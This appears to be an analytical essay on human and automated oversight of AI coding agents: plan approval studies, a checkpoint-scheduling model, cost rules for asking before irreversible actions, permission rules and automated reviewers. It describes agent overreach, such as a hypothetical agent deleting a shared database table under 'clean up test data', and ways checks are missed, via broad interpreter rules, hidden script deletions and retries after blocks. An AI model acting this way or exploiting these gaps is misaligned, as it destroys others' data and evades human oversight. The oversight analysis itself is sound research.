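An interface could try to make people read more critically. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In three of the tasks, the AI's plan had a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Participants saw the resulting draft along with the plan, so they had more information than someone who approves a plan without seeing a draft.

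Before making a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who were asked the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were about half those of the "Proceed" group (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but I wouldn't add that question to an approval step because the results are too inconsistent.

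### Stating preferences

Plan review looks more useful for telling an agent what you want. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people made or analysed spreadsheets with an AI agent, using a plan for one task but not for another. Ten of them (42%) changed the first plan they saw. That is close to Anthropic's 39%, even though these plans had no planted errors. The tasks, such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a film, depended heavily on taste. The 42% is a share of people rather than plans, but it suggests that people may often send plans back for reasons unrelated to danger.

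When people used plan mode, they gave 37% of their new requirements in answer to questions the agent asked before writing the plan, and only 7% after seeing a plan. They also went through fewer rounds of corrections afterwards (an average of 1.4, compared with 2.2 without a plan), although the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8).

The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without a plan, but people preferred having one. Fourteen praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan's steps, though only two had edited any. Kumar and colleagues argue that a feeling of control has value in itself. That feeling may make the tool more pleasant to use, but it could also make people overestimate how much they have checked.

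*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code. In a 12-person study, participants often edited the agent's plan before the work started, usually to add their own preferences.

The researchers also had a language model play the user on 162 test questions. The simulated user, which had human-written notes on how to solve each question, raised the share of completed tasks from 30.3% to 51.9%. This gain can't all be attributed to plan feedback, because the simulated user could also help when the agent got stuck, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks.

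### What the agent has yet to discover

However carefully people read a plan, they can't approve or reject something that isn't in it. Wang and colleagues point out that while an agent works, new goals emerge, outside conditions change, and the agent has to revise its approach. They conclude that permission given in advance can't be a complete solution.

Suppose that the agent in the payment example proposes this plan:

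1. Install the new payment library and convert amounts from dollars to cents.
2. Rename the payment function and update the code that calls it.
3. Run the tests, fix any failures and clean up test data.

The developer approves the plan. The tests still pass because the agent hasn't installed the new library yet. After the upgrade, the tests fail on old records in the test database, and the agent deletes the table that holds those records. The words "clean up test data" could be stretched to cover that command, but the developer had in mind a few temporary records that the tests create, and the plan didn't mention the table or the other teams that use it. The deletion is overreach, since the developer never agreed to delete colleagues' data.

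More research during planning would have helped. The agent could have checked which database the tests use and whether anyone else connects to it. But to learn that the old records would fail, it would have had to try the upgrade, perhaps in a separate copy of the project.

Adding detail to the plan also makes it harder to read. Kumar and colleagues limited their agent's plans to seven one-sentence steps, without low-level technical details. Some participants in the studies by He and colleagues and by Mozannar and colleagues complained that the plans were too detailed or wordy. If the payment plan listed all 40 tool calls, the developer would have to read most of what plan approval was supposed to spare them.

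### Departing from the plan

An agent can also get a task wrong after a person approves a good plan. In He and colleagues' study, the agent had a plan of the highest quality in 717 cases and still produced a wrong result in 235 of them (33%). In the Japan task, for example, it often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting people correct the agent as it worked raised the success rate for that task from 6% to 23% among those who couldn't edit the plan.

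Someone who watches the agent mark steps as complete may not notice that it has departed from the plan. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. Some participants overlooked where an error began because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

Better records of the work help only up to a point. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's actions helped 12 participants find errors faster, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

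### Asking again during the work

One remedy is to require a new approval when the plan changes. In Magentic-UI, a coordinating model reviews progress after each round of work. If the model decides that the plan no longer fits, it writes a new one and sends it to the user for approval.

This works when the agent recognises the change. If the agent in the payment example treats the deletion as part of "clean up test data", it has no reason to ask again. New approvals can also become frequent. Magentic-UI revised its plan 52.9% of the time in a set of difficult browser tasks. Some participants in the user study found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. A product could skip the second approval when the revision does only what the user asked, and keep it for changes that the agent introduces.

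Another remedy is to require separate approval for some consequential steps, even if the plan mentions them. Magentic-UI checks each proposed action before it runs and asks the user about those it classes as irreversible or potentially harmful. In the payment example, a rule requiring approval to delete any database table would stop the agent however it interpreted the plan. But the rule works only if the system recognises the deletion, and it may miss one carried out by a script.

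The remedies cover different problems:

| What happens after approval | New approval when the plan changes | Separate approval for database deletions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the shared table | Only if the agent treats the deletion as a change | Yes, if the check recognises the command |
| The new library can't issue refunds, so the agent switches to another | Yes, if the agent reports the switch | No |
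| The agent removes the check on negative amounts | Only if the agent treats the removal as a change | No |

A developer can also approve only part of the plan. The spreadsheet agent let people run a plan up to a chosen step and inspect the result before continuing, and 6 of the 24 participants did so. For the payment upgrade, a good place to stop would be after the first test run with the new library. The developer would then know that the old records fail and could tell the agent to use a fresh copy of the database.

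That pause probably wouldn't reveal the missing check on negative amounts, because the tests pass without it.

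## Calculating how often an agent should stop

In hindsight, the agent in the payment example should have paused after its first test run, but a product's designers have to choose its stops before anyone knows where the errors will be. *When Should Users Check?* treats this as a scheduling problem. Each stop takes some of a person's time, but skipping one lets an error carry over into later steps, which the agent then has to redo.

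### What the model counts

The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of them checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps in order until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that step on.

The model adds up the time these four activities take. It leaves out the agent's first attempt, which takes the same time under any schedule. Each step has some probability of success, and once a step fails, every later result counts as wrong until the person corrects the error.

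| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | The last step the person has confirmed (0 at the start) |
| *j* | The step after which the agent next stops |
| *T*(*i*, *j*) | Expected time to finish from *i* if the next stop comes after *j* and all later stops are in the best places |
| *V*(*i*) | The lowest *T*(*i*, *j*) for any choice of *j*, or zero once the person has confirmed the last step |
| *C* | Time to confirm the result at *j* |
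| *S* | Probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* succeeds |
| *F*(*m*) | Probability that step *m* is the first to fail |
| *D*(*m*) | Time to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m* |
| *K*(*m*) | Time to tell the agent how to fix step *m* |
| *R*(*m*) | Time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j* |

The expected time is then:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *S* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

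The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The person always spends time *C* confirming. If everything up to *j* is right, only the time for the steps after *j* remains. If step *m* was the first to fail, the person diagnoses and corrects it, the agent redoes the work, and the last confirmed step is now *m* − 1. *V*(*m* − 1) appears at the end because the redone steps can fail too.

The researchers find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves the shortest version of a problem first and builds on the answer. The program starts with the last step and works backwards, so when it reaches an early step, it has already calculated the best way to finish from each later one.

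### Two steps by hand

Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed with probability 0.9, and that confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. We can leave out correction time because every error needs correcting under either schedule.

Take a single step with a check after it. The check costs 1. One time in ten the step has failed, so the person spends 1 on diagnosis, the agent spends 1 redoing the step, and they are back where they started. If *V* is the expected cost:

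*V* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*), so *V* = 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33

Checking after each of the two steps means doing this twice, for a total of about 2.67.

Now suppose the only check comes at the end, at an expected cost of *E*. With probability 0.1, the first step failed. The person inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task starts over. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, only the second step failed. The person inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and a single step remains to confirm, at a cost of 1.33. So:

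*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *E* = 1.69 / 0.9 ≈ 1.88

The same calculation with a success probability of 0.5 reverses the order.

| Chance that each step succeeds | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The two schedules tie when each step succeeds about 62% of the time. These figures assume the agent keeps to one schedule after an error. In the full model, the agent would switch to the better one, which lowers the worse schedule's figures to 2.59 and 8.25 but doesn't change which schedule is better.

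### How far apart to place the stops

For longer tasks in which errors are rare, there is a quick approximation. It isn't from the paper, but it uses the same costs. Let *q* be the chance that a step fails, *c* the time to confirm, *d* the time to inspect one step and *r* the time to redo one. If the agent stops every *n* steps, confirming costs *c*/*n* per step. An error falls on average about halfway between stops, so the person inspects roughly *n*/2 steps and the agent redoes roughly *n*/2. The total per step is therefore about:

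*c*/*n* + *q* × (*n*/2) × (*d* + *r*)

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

*n* ≈ √(2*c* / (*q* × (*d* + *r*)))

In one of their simulations, the researchers assumed that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting 3 and redoing a step 10. With a 5% failure rate, as in the payment example, the agent should then stop about every five calls. The interval doubles when the failure rate falls to a quarter, so the agent should stop about every 12 calls at 1% and about every 25 at 0.25%.

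The paper's own results for a 16-step task follow the same pattern. When steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a stop after nearly every step. At 99%, it had a single stop at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the others, the best schedule had more stops there.

People seem to step in less as agents improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That fits the model, though staff may also have intervened less because they had grown used to the agent.

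### The experiment

The researchers tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent whose speed and errors the researchers had set in advance. The agent filled an online shopping cart, edited images, or played *Overcooked*, a cooking game. The errors came from real agents' failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. When participants found the first wrong step, they marked it and the agent redid everything from that step.

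Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The error came at the same point both times, but the content differed so that people couldn't rely on remembering the answer.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 47.6 s (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 17.4 s (7.5%) |
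| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 49.0 s (15.6%) |

Overall, intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redoing time by 22%. In the survey afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred one check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

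The saving depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

All six trials in each person's comparison contained an error. A seventh trial had none, so that people wouldn't expect an error every time. At the success rates in the table, roughly a third of real tasks would have no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those tasks. The average saving in practice would therefore probably be smaller than 13.54%. The success rates also came from 2025 agents. With a much more reliable agent, the best schedule under the model would be a single check at the end, so there would be no saving.

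The experiment also doesn't show that the schedule beats checking every step, because nobody tested that on people. The researchers compared it only in simulation, running each schedule 5,000 times, with random schedules in which each step had a fixed chance of being followed by a check. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and checks after almost every step took a lot of time. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. This suggests that when steps are much alike, the number of checks matters more than their exact positions.

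### When the reviewer misses an error

The model assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one. Even the people in the preliminary study, who knew to look for errors, failed to identify an existing one in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these trials involved a hotel booking where it was debatable what counted as wrong. In the other three, people could tell the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error occurred.

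A missed error also directs later checks to the wrong steps. Once a person confirms a step, all earlier steps count as correct in the model, so the next diagnosis starts after the error. In the payment example, a developer who confirmed the work after the agent removed the check on negative amounts would have no reason to look at that change again.

The model includes no penalty for errors that remain in the finished work, so a reviewer who approved everything at a glance would score very well on completion time.

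Errors that the reviewer misses could also lead to fewer checks. The researchers suggest starting with a success rate from benchmarks and updating it as the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of steps, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the failures, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. If the system counts every missed failure as a success, it will eventually estimate a failure rate of about 1.4%. With the times used above, the agent would then stop every 11 steps instead of every four.

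### Errors that nobody can undo

The other assumption is that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true of a deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person, and that time isn't the only thing that matters.

The study's participants also wanted the schedule to account for a task's importance. One wanted frequent checks for "something elaborate like trip planning" but a single check at the end for groceries. The schedule depends on how often the agent fails and how long the repair takes, so it placed frequent checks in the shopping task, where errors were common but minor.

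For an action that nobody can undo, a simple comparison of expected costs works better. Let *e* be the chance that the action is an error, *h* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *a* the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With a question, the cost is *a*, plus the loss from errors the reviewer misses, which is *e* × (1 − *h*) × *L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

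*e* × *h* × *L* > *a*

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is an error, the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, and each question takes 10 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Each question then costs about $0.28. When the possible loss is $100, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.001 × 0.136 × $100, or about $0.014, so it isn't worth the cost. Asking becomes worthwhile when the possible loss is $10,000, because it prevents an expected loss of $1.36.

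The break-even point is a loss of about $2,060, but it shifts a good deal with assumptions such as the wage. Anthropic estimated that the tasks people typically bring to its chatbot would take them 1.4 hours and cost $55 in labour, or about $39 an hour.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2,060 |
| The reviewer's time costs $39 an hour | $800 |
| One action in 100 is an error | $206 |
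| The reviewer catches 17% of errors | $1,650 |
| The reviewer catches 5% of errors | $5,600 |
| The reviewer also refuses 5% of sound actions, at a cost of two minutes each | $3,280 |

The last row adds the loss from refusing sound actions, which the simple rule leaves out. If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of sound actions and each refusal causes a loss of *w*, asking is worthwhile only when *e* × *h* × *L* exceeds *a* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *w*. The extra term can be large if reviewers block safe commands as often as the players of Wauters's browser game did. In about a third of the game's sessions, the penalties for approving threats and blocking safe commands exceeded the credit for correct decisions.

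The loss can also depend on facts that the agent doesn't have. The command that divided Wauters's players most evenly displays the settings file for the user's command line. This is harmless for developers who keep no secrets in the file, but it exposes the passwords or keys that others store there. A product that assigned this command the same loss for everyone would ask some people too often and others not often enough.

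In the payment example, suppose there is a 1% chance that deleting a table is a mistake, and that replacing the data would cost the other teams $20,000. Asking first would prevent an expected loss of $27.20, about 100 times the cost of asking. Asking before a test run that takes a minute to repeat would prevent a loss of a small fraction of a cent.

But a question can be worth asking even if it offers little protection. With a possible loss of $10,000 and a 13.6% catch rate, asking reduces the expected loss only from $10 to $8.64. A reliable backup that made the action reversible would remove nearly all of the expected loss, so it would be the better choice if it cost less than a few dollars.

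Expected loss is also the same for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000. A small company could survive losing $10,000 but perhaps not $10 million. That is a good reason to have some fixed stops that don't depend on an estimate. The researchers propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

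### How one prompt affects the others

The rule so far covers each question separately and leaves out any decline in the reviewer's attention. If answering prompts lowered the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, the downside of asking a question includes the errors it causes the reviewer to miss later.

Suppose a session contains 10 important actions that could each cause a $10,000 loss, and one in 1,000 of them is an error. The expected loss is $100, and a reviewer who catches 17% of errors prevents $17 of it. Now suppose the agent first asks about 50 minor actions, each with a possible loss of $100 and the same error rate, and the catch rate for the important actions falls to 5%. The reviewer now prevents $5 of the expected loss from the important actions.

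The 50 extra questions take $14 of the reviewer's time and reduce protection by $12, but prevent less than $1 of loss from the minor actions. The lost protection adds 24 cents to the cost of each extra question, nearly doubling it from 28 cents.

A product that decides on each prompt separately can ask too often, even if each question passes the test on its own. To avoid this, it would have to compare whole sets of prompts or count the expected effect on later answers among the downsides of asking.

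### When the agent has to wait

A question that takes ten seconds to answer can also delay the work by hours. If an agent starts at 10 p.m. and asks a question an hour later, it may wait until morning for an answer. If losing the night's work costs $50, the break-even loss in the example rises from about $2,060 to about $370,000. The cost is much lower if the agent can do other work while it waits.

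In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The figure covers interactive sessions, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The study itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and concludes that human attention now limits how much the agents get done.

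At that rate, an agent that works for one hour spends four hours waiting for human input. Doubling its speed would shorten the session from five hours to four and a half, while halving the waits would shorten it to three. But only some of the waiting is for approvals, because the agent also waits for new instructions and answers to questions. If approvals accounted for a tenth of the waiting, removing them would save 24 minutes out of five hours.

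Agents can wait a long time even when people respond quickly. Suppose a developer runs five agents, and each needs a minute of attention after every minute of work. The developer can help only one at a time, so each agent works for one minute in five and spends the other four waiting or getting help, even though the developer never takes a break. A sixth agent wouldn't increase the total work done, and every minute the developer spent on an unnecessary prompt would keep another agent waiting longer.

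How much idle agents matter is less clear. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An hour's wait for an answer does little harm if nobody needs the agent's work that day.

The timing model also changes when the user has other work to do while the agent runs. In the confirmation experiment, the agent's execution took up 78% of the total time, and participants had nothing else to do meanwhile. A developer who can turn to another task loses less time when an agent has to redo its steps, and needs time to get back into the work at each stop. Both differences favor fewer stops.

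People can't make up for fewer stops by reading everything the agents write. Hochstein quotes the study's estimates of how long it would take to read one week's output at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week.

According to the Korean summary, code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than code written by people. This is mildly reassuring, though people revert only the faults they notice.

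Anthropic's employees have started to manage the demand for their attention, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. One of Hochstein's examples is an agent that sorts other agents' requests. An engineer in the study complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as for serious help, like a child who sounds as desperate about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Sorting the questions by expected loss would put a question about deleting a shared table ahead of one about naming a function, even if the agent had asked about the name first.

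## Sorting actions so that only some need sign-off

Nobody can estimate the chance of an error and the size of the loss for every command an agent might run, so products sort actions into groups, let most actions run, and require approval only for those that look consequential. The sorting can follow rules the user writes, categories the product's designers fix in advance, or a second model's judgement.

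### What makes an action consequential

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator when it takes medium-risk actions, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), Singapore's technology regulator asks organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and actions covered by limits the user has set.

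This guidance and the products' own rules together give five criteria. In the table, a force-push is a command that overwrites a project's shared history.

| Criterion | Less consequential | More consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Deleting build files that the next build recreates | Deleting a table that has no backup |
| Size of loss | Overwriting a scratch file | Deleting rows from a live shop's orders |
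| Effect on other people | Cancelling a job the agent started | Cancelling a colleague's job |
| Sensitivity of data | Uploading a public manual | Uploading customer records |
| What the user asked for | Force-pushing a branch the user named | Force-pushing because the user said "clean up the repo" |

An action can be serious on one criterion and harmless on the rest. Nobody can recall a sent email, but the user may have asked for exactly that email. Uploading customer records destroys nothing, but it may do more harm than anything else the agent does.

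The last criterion is the hardest to apply. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation, but not of that job, which could have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic rates actions in recorded sessions on two separate scales. One measures harm, from 0 for a reversible local change, through 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measures how explicitly the user asked for the action.

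### Why the tool's name is not enough

The same tool can do something routine in one place and something serious in another, so a simple list of dangerous tools isn't enough to decide which actions need approval. Uploading code to a team's private repository is an ordinary part of programming, but uploading it to a public repository publishes the company's code, and deleting it later won't recover the copies that other people have made.

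The exact command can be just as ambiguous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes `make clean && make` to remove old build files and recompile a program. The "clean" step deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's history in another. In the payment example, a command that deletes a table would be harmless on the developer's own copy of the test database but destructive on the shared one.

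Sorting actions well requires knowing the context of a command as well as the command itself. Before a push, Claude Code's automated reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any.

The reviewer can't look up everything. By default, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online copies of the project that were already connected. A company's own storage counts as external until somebody lists it as trusted, so a new user can expect some false alarms over routine uploads.

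### Standing rules

Many users create their first standing rule from a permission prompt, by choosing "always allow" or "don't ask again".

The rule often covers more than the command on the screen. Kiro's *Permissions* describes a developer who wants to stop prompts for `git add contents/docs/`, which stages the changes in one folder. Kiro suggests the pattern `git add *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers every folder. For a file named `.env.local`, it suggests `.env*`, which covers all files whose names start with `.env`, and these often hold passwords. The developer can narrow the suggestion before saving it, and can limit it to one session or one project.

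When Claude Code asks for approval to run `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`. Anthropic explains that this rule applies to every future session in the same project. Approvals of file edits, by contrast, expire when the session ends. The saved rule still permits `npm test` if the tests change, so next month's tests may do things that today's don't without the user being asked again.

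Rules for interpreters, the programs that run scripts, are even broader. Suppose a developer allows every command that begins with `python`. If the agent runs Python 20 times a day, 250 days a year, that rule covers about 5,000 commands a year, and most of the scripts don't exist yet when the developer approves the rule. If the agent in the payment example put the table deletion in a Python script, the developer would see no prompt.

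As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that are nearly equivalent. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts.

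*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. OpenAI recommends rules that name a specific task, such as running a project's tests.

Rules can also block actions or require a prompt. These rules are less dangerous when they are too broad, because they cause delays that the user will notice and can fix, whereas an overly broad "allow" rule lets harm through unnoticed. Kiro, like Claude Code, applies the strictest rule that matches, so a developer's personal "allow" rule can't override a company's block.

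Kiro also asks before every shell command in a newly opened project, even commands that a saved rule allows, until the user marks the project as trusted. That seems sensible, since the user saved the rule while working on other code.

### Fixed tiers

Designers can also sort actions before any user sees a prompt. Claude Code's automatic mode has three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files needs no review.
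2. Edits to files inside the project need no review either, because the developer can inspect them later in a diff.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the automated reviewer.

Suppose the payment agent's 40 calls consist of 16 reads and searches, 12 file edits and 12 shell commands that no rule covers. Only the 12 commands, including the table deletion, would go to the reviewer. The edit that removes the check on negative amounts is in the second tier, so it would go ahead without approval, and the developer would have to find it in the diff.

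That division fits the difference between actions and edits, but it relies on somebody reading the diff. It also needs exceptions for edits that take effect at once or change the agent's own limits. Claude Code sends the reviewer any edit to certain protected files, even those inside the project. Kiro never lets the agent change its permission files, and outside its cloud service it always asks before the agent changes Git's internal files or the editor's settings.

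The first tier has a gap too, because a file can contain secrets. Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the working folders, and the user can allow or forbid such reads from then on. Inside the project, the agent can read a password without review, and the check comes only when it tries to send the password somewhere.

In OpenAI's Codex, whether an action needs approval depends mainly on where it takes effect. By default, commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit one designated folder and run local programs without approval, but can't use the network. It has to request permission to do anything else. Deleting the shared table would require permission because the database is on another machine, but deleting the developer's own source files in the project folder would not.

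This kind of boundary is easy to enforce because the software doesn't have to interpret the command. But it is a crude measure of how much an action matters. Looking up a public web page crosses the boundary and is usually trivial, while a deletion inside it can destroy a day's work.

### Anthropic's two-stage reviewer

An automated reviewer is meant to assess what the tiers can't. In Claude Code, it receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the user's standing instructions for the project. Anthropic described it in March 2026 as working in two stages.

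The first stage is a fast yes-or-no check, with instructions to block if in doubt. Any action that passes runs. If the check flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or releases the action.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
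| Misses, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check examines only actions the first one flagged, so adding it can reduce false alarms but not misses. Of all overreach cases, 17% got through: the first check passed about 6.6%, and the second released the other 10.4%.

The exchange looks reasonable when overreach is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 reviewed calls are overreach:

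| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 93 | 83 |
| Sound calls blocked | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| Share of blocked calls that are overreach | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

The second check catches 10 fewer bad actions but avoids about 8,000 false alarms. This matters even more if a person has to look at what the reviewer stops. When only one in 92 of those actions is bad, that person is in much the same position as the baggage screeners who miss rare targets. With the second check, one in six is bad, which gives the person a reason to read carefully.

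The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the reviewer accepted that as consent to a force-push. In the payment example, if the developer had written "fix the tests and clean up afterwards", a reviewer might likewise correctly identify the deletion of a table but treat it as part of the cleanup.

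Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, which might contain planted instructions. The reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it received both. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

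The drawback is that the reviewer lacks some useful facts. If a query shows that four other teams use the test database, only the agent sees the result. The current default rules partly compensate by blocking the deletion of any lasting resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. Under that rule, the reviewer should block the table deletion even without knowing who else uses the table.

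Anthropic has since changed the rules and the model. In an exercise by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, the reviewer initially missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks, and 7% after changes that included giving it more information about the project. On attacks that Anthropic had never been shown, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. In August, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted among professional testers' prompts. The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% come from tests that used different actions, so they don't show a trend.

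### OpenAI, Cursor and Kiro

Other companies have built similar reviewers on top of different rules and boundaries.

| Product | What runs without the reviewer | What the reviewer can decide | What still reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads, most edits in the project, commands under narrow "allow" rules | Allow or block | Actions under an "ask" rule; prompts after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
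| Codex | Whatever the sandbox and the rules permit | Allow or deny | Cases where the agent finds no safer route; requests to control desktop apps |
| Cursor | Many commands covered by an approved list or sandbox | Allow or block | Some blocked actions |
| Kiro | Actions under an "allow" rule | Allow, block or ask | Unclear actions; actions under an "ask" rule; prompts after 3 blocked steps in a row |

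OpenAI says that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with its reviewer than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but the reviewer allowed 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked. That makes 3 stops instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction.

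The factor of 200 measures interruptions, not safety, since a system that approved everything would never stop. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also caught 99.3% of the planted-instruction attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. With attacks that deleted or altered data included, the figure was 90.2%, though OpenAI argues that most of those misses weren't serious.

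OpenAI tested for false alarms on requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer allowed 99.1% of them. This test assumes that the staff were right to approve every request. Since people approve many dangerous commands, the reviewer may have been right not to allow some of the others.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and it can inspect files before deciding, though it rarely does so. In the payment example, an earlier query might therefore show it that other teams use the database. It would also receive any justification the agent had given for deleting the table. Neither company has published a test of the two approaches on the same actions, so I can't say which is better.

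Cursor's reviewer can also read files. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of `python script.py`, where whether to allow the command depends on what the script contains. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

Cursor's engineers tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from their colleagues' work and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran the same case repeatedly, and if the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that its instructions were too vague and rewrote them. Inconsistency is a particular problem when an agent retries, because a second attempt may pass after the first is blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses.

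Kiro's reviewer is the only one of the four that can return "unsure". Giri and Raina report that in a week of internal use, rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer examined about 30%. The reviewer sent about 2% of those it examined to the user and blocked under 1%. For 10,000 actions, that comes to about 3,000 reviews, 60 questions to the user and fewer than 30 blocks. Giri and Raina don't publish a miss rate either.

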